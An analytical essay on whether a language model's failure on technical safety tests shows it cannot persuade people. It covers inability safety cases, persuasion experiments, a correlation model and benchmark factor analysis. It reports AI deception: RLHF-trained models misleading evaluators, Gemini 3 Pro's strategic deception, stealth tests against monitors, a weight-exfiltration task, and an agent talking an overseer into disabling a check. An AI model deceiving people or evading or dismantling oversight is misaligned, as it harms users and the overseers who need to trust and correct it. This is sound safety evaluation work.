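# Does failing technical tests show that a language model cannot persuade people?

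## Inability arguments and what counts as persuasion

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users. Before releasing a new model, developers usually test whether it could help cause serious harm, and outside evaluators sometimes do the same. Much of this testing measures whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or work for long periods without human help. These are technical tests, which a model passes by getting an answer right or making a piece of software work.

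Suppose a model fails all of these technical tests: it cannot find the flaw in a practice server, gets most questions about dangerous pathogens wrong, and soon gets stuck when given a computer to itself. These results do not show that the model would be unable to cause a catastrophe if it tried, because it can also affect the world by talking to people, and none of the tests measures whether it can change anyone's mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, starts from the observation that influencing other people's beliefs is one of the main things language is for. A model that has learned from hundreds of billions of words of such language could plausibly be good at persuasion even if it is poor at hacking.

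Assessments of real models leave the same gap. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR argued from its performance on software tasks that neither this model nor its likely successors over the next six months could automate AI research or survive on the internet without human support, and that the risk of an AI takeover was therefore very low. METR listed "persuasive abilities" among the things it had not examined.

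### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the term in *Safety Cases* (2024). Such an argument is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They say the developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe during the period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

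They describe four grounds for safety, including inability, and explain them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). The inability argument is strong for an infant, who cannot even walk, but weaker for a bedridden adult, who may be able to talk a guard into bringing him the diamond.

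The standard inability argument begins with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, listing the strategies by which the model or its users could bring about the harm. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, a safe exercise that anyone able to carry out the real strategy should also be able to do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations, since a model may have a skill that it does not display under ordinary prompting. Finally, the developer has to argue that the model will still lack the skill after users modify it or build software around it, and that the red team was about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

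Every later step in the sequence depends on the list of strategies. Clymer and colleagues describe, only as examples, a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, and a model that breaks into a laboratory's servers. None of these strategies consists of talking people into something, so a model's failure on the matching proxy tasks would not show whether it could do that.

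*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyber attack in detail, and its template shows exactly where an inference from technical failure to general safety goes wrong. The template breaks a large claim into smaller ones in two main ways. Decomposition splits the claim into parts, so "this system poses no unacceptable risk" becomes separate claims about cyber attack, weapons and loss of control, each with its own safety case. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, so "the system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system failed this set of vulnerability exercises". The developer must then show that the list of risk areas is complete, to justify the decomposition, and that the exercises represent the real activity, to justify the substitution.

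Someone who infers from failed cyber tests that a model cannot influence people has either left influence off the list of risks to test for or treated hacking tests as a measure of it. Institutions' lists differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists human influence separately from cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems in *Our Research Agenda*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Microsoft's safety framework tracks weapons, cyber attack and autonomy but omits persuasion.

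Goemans and colleagues also recommend testing the easiest dangerous scenarios first. If a model cannot help a complete beginner reach the level of an apprentice hacker, it is unlikely to help with a more sophisticated attack. This reasoning is sensible within one field, where tasks can be roughly ordered by difficulty. It extends to persuasion only if changing people's minds is harder for a language model than beginner-level hacking, and there is no obvious reason to assume so.

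An inability argument has a weakness even within its own field. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case against an inability argument that Google DeepMind had published. Tests record behaviour on particular tasks, but the safety claim is that a capability is absent. By the standards of other safety-critical industries, behavioural tests of an opaque system cannot alone justify a high-stakes decision to deploy it.

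*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones could not, because models would acquire the capabilities in question. Much of this has happened for the strongest models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models of that family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Anthropic wrote of an unreleased model that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

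Developers and evaluators still rely on inability arguments. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it tested capability rather than alignment (roughly, whether a model's goals are the intended ones) because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Many smaller, older and freely downloadable models still fail the technical tests, so the argument can still be made for them in its original form.

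### What the tests measure

The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, inside a computer system with a deliberate weakness, and gives the model a command line and some tools. The model passes if it returns the flag. AISI has built more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which require roughly an expert's skill. A biology test can be as simple as a set of written questions. Clymer and colleagues give the example of questions related to bioweapon development, with a score above 50% as the mark to watch for.

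Tests of autonomy use agents, which are models that take many steps with software tools to reach a goal. METR gives an agent tasks in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, mostly using paid human contractors. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. The main result is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. AISI has a more specialised set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must smuggle out the file containing a model's learned parameters while doing a legitimate job under automated monitoring.

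A persuasion experiment needs people. In the design that AISI describes in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, participants first rate how far they agree with a political statement. They then have a back-and-forth conversation with a model whose instructions are to win them over, and afterwards they rate the statement again. A control group gives ratings too but has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end:

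persuasive effect = average final rating after the conversation − average final rating in the control group

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the statement "The government should tax sugary drinks" from 0 to 100. Those who talked to the model finish at an average of 58 and the control group at 51, so the effect is 7 points. If both groups had started at 50, comparing the first group's ratings before and after would have given 8, but one of those points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because answering the same question twice makes people think again. The first rating is still useful because it lets the analysis adjust for differences in where people started.

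Measuring persuasion is different from checking for a captured flag or marking an exam. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, explained that influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and the setting in which people meet the system. A coding benchmark measures only the model's output. Evaluators more often use cheaper methods of studying influence, such as conversations with simulated users, but these show only whether a model produces persuasive-looking arguments, not whether anyone would believe them. Gausen's team therefore treats randomised experiments with human participants as the gold standard.

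### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The experiment counts every change of opinion alike, whether the model used good evidence or a lie, though much of the worry about AI influence is about lies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides terms for distinguishing these two kinds of persuasion.

One definition of persuasion is influence on a belief or an action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It excludes coercion, which works through threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. For practical purposes, persuasion is any other communication that changes what a person believes or does.

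They separate persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by deceit or pressure. They define a manipulative output more fully as one that is likely to shape or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Someone can also manipulate a person without saying anything false, for example by playing on their guilt.

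El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach uses both in one conversation, citing sound evidence for exercise and shaming the client about his body. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. A person may follow good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

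AISI divides the field differently. Gausen defines influence as an AI system getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Its three component capabilities are deception, where the model deliberately and strategically misinforms the user; persuasion, where it directly convinces the user to adopt a belief or take an action; and relationship-seeking, where it encourages the user to treat it as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Gausen separates deception from persuasion, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues count it as part of persuasion, so one group's result about "persuasion" may cover conduct that another would report separately. El-Sayed and colleagues' older scheme has no separate category for relationship-seeking, and a before-and-after rating of a political statement would probably miss it. Gausen noted that the three capabilities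 often occur together, as when a model uses its rapport with a user to persuade them more effectively.

### Three senses of decoupling

In late October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the remark as a warning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, connects the prediction with an old worry about losing control of AI, which is that a system that cannot yet act in the world for itself might convince people to act for it.

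Altman's prediction is an early statement of the idea that persuasive and technical skill don't always go together. People who say this may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Altman was talking about levels of skill relative to humans. A model might change minds better than most people do and still hack worse than a competent student. To establish this, researchers have to compare the model with people at both activities, and the result will depend on which people they choose, since a professional campaigner is harder to out-argue than a random member of the public.

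Decoupling can also mean a weak correlation across models. To test for this, researchers score many models on technical tests and on persuasion, without comparing them to humans, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. A more elaborate version asks whether a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models on many benchmarks. Suppose ten models improve in perfect step on hacking and persuasion tests, but are always far closer to human level at persuasion. The two abilities are then decoupled in their level relative to humans, but not in their correlation across models. An evaluator who knew this pattern could still use a hacking score to estimate how persuasive an eleventh model would be, but would be wrong to assume that a model far below human level at hacking must also be far below it at persuasion.

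The remaining sense is separate trainability. Persuasion and hacking are separately trainable if post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial learning from text, can make a model much more persuasive without changing its hacking ability. This may be possible even where the scores of released models correlate strongly, because large developers tend to improve everything at once with more computing power and data, and the correlation can reflect that. Someone who downloads an open model can instead train it on examples of successful persuasion. Clymer and colleagues require a developer to show that a model will stay incapable through any modification during its period of use. If persuasion is separately trainable, repeating the technical tests on the modified model would not reveal that it had become more persuasive, because it would still fail them.

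## When failure on one test says something about another

Failing a hacking test can be evidence about a model's ability to persuade, even though the test does not measure persuasion. If models that are bad at hacking are nearly always unpersuasive, a low hacking score suggests that a model is also bad at persuasion. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two skills correlate across models, and on how much of each skill a model needs before it becomes dangerous.

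### A model with two thresholds

The relevant calculation comes from personnel psychology. In 1939 Taylor and Russell calculated what share of the applicants hired on the basis of a test will be good at the job. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, describes their model. Every applicant has a test score and a level of job performance. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and their correlation is r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff on the test, and a hire succeeds if their performance is above another cutoff.

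Employers care mostly about the people they hire, but failing a test shows inability only if hardly anyone who fails could have done the job. In one of the guide's examples, an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on a test that correlates at 0.35 with performance, and half of all applicants would succeed if hired. The guide's figures imply that 45% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. That is close to the 50% for all applicants, so failing such a test is very weak evidence of inability.

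For language models, let T be technical skill and P persuasive skill, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the models under consideration. About 16% of models lie more than one standard deviation above the average. Let t and p be the levels at which technical and persuasive skill become dangerous. The inability argument needs this probability to be small:

Pr(P > p, given T < t) = Pr(P > p and T < t) / Pr(T < t)

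Suppose the correlation r is 0.9, which would be very strong, and both thresholds lie one standard deviation above the mean. Then 84.1% of models fail the technical test, and 4.3% of all models fail it but exceed the persuasion threshold. Dividing 4.3 by 84.1 gives about 5%, so about one in twenty of the models judged safe because they fail the technical test is dangerously persuasive.

If we lower the persuasion threshold to the mean and change nothing else, the share of all models that fail the technical test but exceed the persuasion threshold rises to 34.2%. The probability that a model exceeds the persuasion threshold, given that it fails the technical test, rises to 41%. The table gives this probability for other correlations, always with the technical threshold one standard deviation above the mean.

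| Persuasion threshold | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 15.9% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 0% |
| At the mean | 50.0% | 44.3% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In the bottom row, the correlation hardly matters. Even when it is perfect, so that every model has the same standing on both skills, all the models between the mean and one standard deviation above it fail the technical test but are over the persuasion threshold. A correlation measures how well two rankings agree, but does not measure how high in each ranking the danger begins. If models cross the persuasion threshold at a lower point on the common scale, failing the technical test does not show that a model is below the persuasion threshold, even when the correlation is high.

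These figures treat the technical test as pass or fail, but the actual score is more informative. If r is 0.9 and the persuasion threshold is at the mean, a model one standard deviation below average on technical skill has only a 2% chance of exceeding that threshold. For a model that narrowly fails the technical test, at 0.9 standard deviations above average, the chance is 97%. Failing the test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model cannot persuade people if it fails very badly, but useless as evidence if it just misses. This is a problem for a developer whose newest model usually comes closer to passing than the one before it.

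If r is 0.9 and both thresholds are one standard deviation above the mean, the technical test misses 27% of the dangerous persuaders. If both thresholds are two standard deviations above the mean, it misses 41%. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) describes the general pattern that extreme cases on one variable are seldom equally extreme on another, even when the two correlate. For example, professional basketball players in the NBA average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league.

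The normal distribution is an assumption here, as the software guide warns its users. Released models are also a poor match for a pool of job applicants. A few companies make most of the strong ones, often by modifying an earlier model, and the average changes with each release.

### Why persuasion might come first

Much of the text that a language model learns from is persuasive writing, such as sales letters and campaign speeches, so learning to continue it is practice in persuasion. Written accounts of hacking, by contrast, usually leave out the failed attempts, and responding to those is part of the skill. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's early model GPT-3, argued that language models are naturally good at copying the signs of group identity and at sounding wise. It guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish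 and feigned empathy, more than on careful and consistent argument.

The essay also argued that persuasion is easy to practise. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report what they now believe. Training a model on rewards that arrive within minutes or even a few days is much easier than training it to carry out plans over years. The essay nevertheless gave only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, and 30% for each of two milder forms, a companion and an assistant that people come to trust. It called these numbers "very made-up".

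Training on text alone teaches a model to write like people in general, most of whom are not very persuasive. Later training can make it more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This rewards the model for winning approval, which it can do by being right or by seeming right.

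*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared human approval of a model's answers with their correctness before and after RLHF. After the training, human evaluators approved of more answers, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers substantially more often. On a question-answering task they marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence, and on a programming task they did so mainly with 75% confidence. Models trained on a different reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model more convincing without making it more capable. However, it covers only a narrow kind of persuasion, since the evaluators were judging whether an answer was right and had no political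 or personal stake in it.

#### Tolerance of error

Another reason is that a mistake can do more damage in a technical task than in a conversation. If a cyber attack takes 20 steps, the attacker gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ends the attack, the chance of success is only 36% (0.95^20). In a conversation, a persuader who makes one weak point can make a better one in the next sentence.

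Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability a, the longest task it can complete half the time is about

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln a

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 14-step task without an error. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps. A model can therefore look nearly as good as an expert on single steps and still fail almost every long task. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself.

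None of these assumptions holds very well. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first step. When they could not reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

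Agents also vary in how often they repair a mistake. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps on tasks that involve using software tools over many turns. If each recovery put the 20-step attack fully back on course, that rate would raise the chance of success only from 36% to 44%, while a 90% recovery rate would raise it to about 90%. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most set-ups eventually recover when the environment signals an error, often after much trial and error. They did worse at keeping track of details when nothing prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the idea that errors compound independently "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In the survey's alternative account, runs tend either to go well or to derail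 badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

The error argument is therefore weak for the best reasoning models but much stronger for small models, which are also the most likely to fail technical tests.

Experiments with people give some support to the other half of the argument, that persuasion can succeed despite mistakes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims that AI and human persuaders made in conversations about British policy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far listeners changed their minds. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Making a false claim did little to hurt a persuader's chances in these conversations, whereas a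 false belief about the target's software can stop an attack.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign false claims at random, so the association may partly reflect other differences between conversations. Their conversations also lasted a median of only 14 minutes, whereas a fraud that depends on a false identity may run for weeks. The model has to keep its story consistent throughout such a fraud, so its errors can compound, and one contradiction could expose it.

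#### A modest human standard

People are not very good at changing each other's minds, which makes the human standard easy to beat. In the same experiments, ordinary people recruited online shifted listeners' views by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control conversation. Elite competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, shifted them by 8.3 points. The ordinary recruits had more than half the effect of the debaters. The gap between ordinary people and experts is far wider in cyber attack, where a random member of the public would make no progress on a task meant for professionals.

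A model that improves steadily will therefore go from below average to above expert fairly quickly in persuasion and very slowly in hacking. This supports decoupling in the sense that a model's level relative to humans can differ between the two skills. Whether it also lowers the persuasion threshold in the two-threshold model depends on when danger begins. Models reach the threshold early if out-arguing people is enough, but if danger requires the ability to persuade millions of people on something they care about, beating a debater by a few points may be nowhere near enough.

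*Risks from AI persuasion* gives reasons to think people are hard to persuade. Human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have done badly, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work on everyone, and political canvassing in the United States appears to have only small effects. But the essay also notes that personal attention has always been scarce. A canvasser has a few minutes with each voter, whereas an AI companion could spend as much time with someone as a spouse does. A model might then be dangerous because of the amount of contact, even if it is no more persuasive per minute than a person.

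### Why the skills might rise together

Good arguments need facts, so a model that knows little about immigration or taxation will soon run out of things to tell a sceptical voter. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. If persuasion depends on recalling many relevant points and fitting them to what the listener has just said, it draws on the same general ability as a biology exam.

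I would expect a weaker model to lose some of this advantage.

The loss may be smaller than it appears, because the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. A model that lacks facts can invent them, as long as they are plausible.

More computing power and training data improve most skills at once, and it would be strange if persuasion were an exception. This is a reason to expect a high correlation between technical and persuasion scores across models, and researchers can measure its size from benchmark results. It doesn't show that passing the technical tests and persuading people require the same level of general ability.

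The evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning makes a model's arguments more persuasive. Reasoning before answering greatly improves performance on long technical tasks. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without reasoning, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to persuade one another with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on for the persuader changed the average success rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan. One possible explanation is that the extra reasoning introduced conflicting points into the argument. The listeners were AI models, however, and people may respond differently. If the result held for people, turning on reasoning would greatly raise a model's technical scores but leave its persuasiveness about the same.

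### Training on answers that a computer can check

Current training methods could make a model's technical skill improve faster than its ability to persuade. Developers now do much of their post-training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Hacking exercises suit this method very well because the model either returns the flag or doesn't, and the developer can reset the practice server and try again thousands of times. Persuasion is much harder to train this way because each attempt takes a person's time, and what someone reports straight after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later. Tadepalli calls persuasion a "fuzzy" task and considers it an open question whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones.

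In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained on 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with scores from a reward model that had learned human preferences. The two copies scored almost the same on technical tests, with 79.8% and 79.2% on a set of mathematics problems and 82.9% and 82.3% on a coding test. But on one conversation benchmark, where a judge compares a model's replies with reference replies, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9% of comparisons and the copy trained on conversation won 61.2%.

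A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3% on the same benchmark. The gap also persisted on a second benchmark after an adjustment for style, so longer or more elaborately formatted replies don't fully explain it.

An evaluator who saw only the technical scores could not have told these two models apart. But the judge was an AI model rating the general quality of replies, so the experiment does not show that either model was better at changing people's minds. The results also partly support the view that the skills rise together, because training on human preferences improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics, however, transferred poorly to the quality of replies.

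If models are trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers, they will reach dangerous technical skill before dangerous persuasive skill, as in the top row of the table. Failing a technical test would then be strong evidence that a model is not dangerously persuasive either. Training on human approval makes the opposite order more likely. Large developers generally use both kinds of training, but outsiders seldom know the proportions.

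### Google's misalignment assessment of Gemini 3 Pro

Developers sometimes argue from a few technical skills to a general conclusion about harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes an assessment of misalignment (unintended goals). Google calls the assessment exploratory and sets no formal criteria for accepting the risk.

The assessment considers three ways a misaligned model might cause severe harm, which are sabotaging code, research, and decisions. Google argues that all three require stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out and use the details of the model's own circumstances. In one of Google's tests of situational awareness, the model can finish its task only by noticing that a configuration setting limits the length of its output and changing that setting. In one test of stealth, the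 model works as a customer-support agent that can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges.

The scores matter because outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness, and that its deceptive behaviour was therefore "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm".

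The argument that severe harm requires stealth is stronger than an argument from correlation. If it is right, a model that lacks stealth cannot cause severe harm, whatever the correlation. But stealth may not be necessary. An agent that cannot evade a check might still openly persuade the person running the check to switch it off.

For the same report, Google also ran an experiment on manipulation with 610 people, but it treated manipulation as misuse, in which a person directs the model against others, and rated it separately. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also places harmful manipulation under misuse, and it uses stealth and situational awareness to mark the level at which misalignment risks may begin. Low scores on stealth and situational awareness don't show how far a model with aims of its own could get people to do what it cannot do itself.

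## What the statistics of benchmark scores show about social skill

Whether more technically skilled models are also more persuasive is partly a question about correlations. Most researchers who study how benchmark scores correlate use factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman developed in the early twentieth century. Spearman had noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Researchers who apply his method to language models' benchmark scores usually find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

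A developer could use this finding to support an inability argument. If one ability determines how well a model does everything, a model that fails the technical tests has little of that ability and should also be unpersuasive. The argument works only if the general factor covers persuasion, and the published analyses contain almost no data on whether it does.

### How factor analysis works

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, the factors, that could have produced the scores:

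x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its levels on the factors, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark reflects each factor.

Suppose there is only one factor, and a coding test has a loading of 0.9 on it and a chemistry test has a loading of 0.8. If the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between the two tests is the product of their loadings, 0.72. The factor explains 81% of the differences between models on the coding test and 64% on the chemistry test, which are the squares of the loadings.

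*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme cases. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. In the other, a single ability produces all the correlation between benchmarks. To place real data between these extremes, the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep.

The usual rules for deciding how many factors to keep rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in the table each factor covers, in units of one benchmark. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it covers more variation than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than chance would produce, based on random tables of the same size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies it to an August 2026 snapshot of frontier models. The first factor had an eigenvalue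 of 9.53, compared with 1.79 at the 95th percentile of the random tables, and covered 79.4% of the variation. No other factor had an eigenvalue above the level expected by chance.

### From three factors to one

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one in the scores of 29 models of the GPT-3 period on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the three factors explained 82% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as one would expect with so few models.

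None of the 27 tasks required a model to deal with another person, but two involved the tone of a text. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic. This task loaded 0.83 on the reasoning factor, along with the mathematics tests. In IMDB, the model judges whether a film review is favourable. This task loaded 0.84 on comprehension and −0.33 on reasoning. Both tasks seem to require sensitivity to tone, yet they loaded mainly on different factors, so it would be risky to predict from a description of a persuasion task which factor it would load on.

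A much larger table gave a simpler picture. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, used 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.84 and one factor that explained 85% of the variation. Most of the tests were multiple-choice exams from a collection called MMLU. Some of the loadings are worth looking at:

| Test | Loading on the general factor | Share of differences explained |
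|---|---|---|
| Marketing exam | 0.98 | 96% |
| Business ethics exam | 0.95 | 90% |
| College mathematics exam | 0.74 | 54% |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 0.57 | 32% |

Marketing, which is largely the study of how to persuade people to buy things, has the joint highest loading of all. But the exam tests knowledge of marketing with four-option multiple-choice questions, so a student can get full marks and still be very bad at selling.

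*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gilles Gignac later analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor covering about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. Their data also came mostly from MMLU, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), so the analysis could show little about social skill.

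#### Sarcasm, humour and toxic comments

Kearns's own data come closer to measuring social understanding. They cover 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. One task is to pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair, and another is to choose the funniest alteration of a famous name.

An ordinary factor analysis of this table gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. When Kearns included size as a separate influence, the analysis instead gave three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Sarcasm, humour and judgements about who or what caused an event all loaded strongly on the 36% factor. Counting objects and reading simple formulas loaded mainly on the largest factor, and keeping track of a long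 sequence of changes loaded mainly on the smallest.

This is the best candidate for a social factor in any of these studies, and it is separate from the step-by-step tracking that long technical tasks require. It is still a weak candidate, because logic puzzles also load on it moderately and scores on it rise clearly with model size. A small model that does badly on technical tests would therefore probably be bad at spotting sarcasm too. Recognising a joke is also easier than using one to persuade someone.

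*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors, one of which it named "social and ethical judgment". An AI model proposed the names after reading summaries of the main benchmarks for each factor. The scores only weakly support that name. The benchmark with the highest loading on the factor was CivilComments, at 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the differences on that task. MMLU came next, at 0.33. DailyDialog, the only task in the table built from everyday dialogue, loaded 0.78 on a general language factor instead.

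The difference between Maimon and colleagues' eight factors and Ilić's single one comes largely from a choice of method. After extracting several factors, an analyst normally rotates them, which re-expresses the same solution in a form that is easier to interpret. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to remain uncorrelated during rotation. Ilić points out that this makes a general factor mathematically impossible, however strongly the benchmarks correlate. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate and found a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

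#### What people prefer

Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena rating. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

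Among the separate skills, general language understanding and specialist factual knowledge were associated with high ratings. Graduate-level reasoning and numerical precision were only weakly related to ratings, which Maimon and colleagues attribute to voters' preference for fluency, brevity and apparent confidence. If the same preference affects whom people believe, the most technical abilities contribute least to being convincing. However, voting for an answer is very different from changing one's mind, and most of these voters presumably had no firm opinion for the model to overcome.

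#### Deep and contingent explanations

More recent tables contain harder benchmarks and still show one main dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that summarises all the variation in a table, not only the part that benchmarks share. The first component accounted for about half of that variation. Its largest weights were on science questions, coding, mathematics and puzzles, and none of them was on a test of influence on people.

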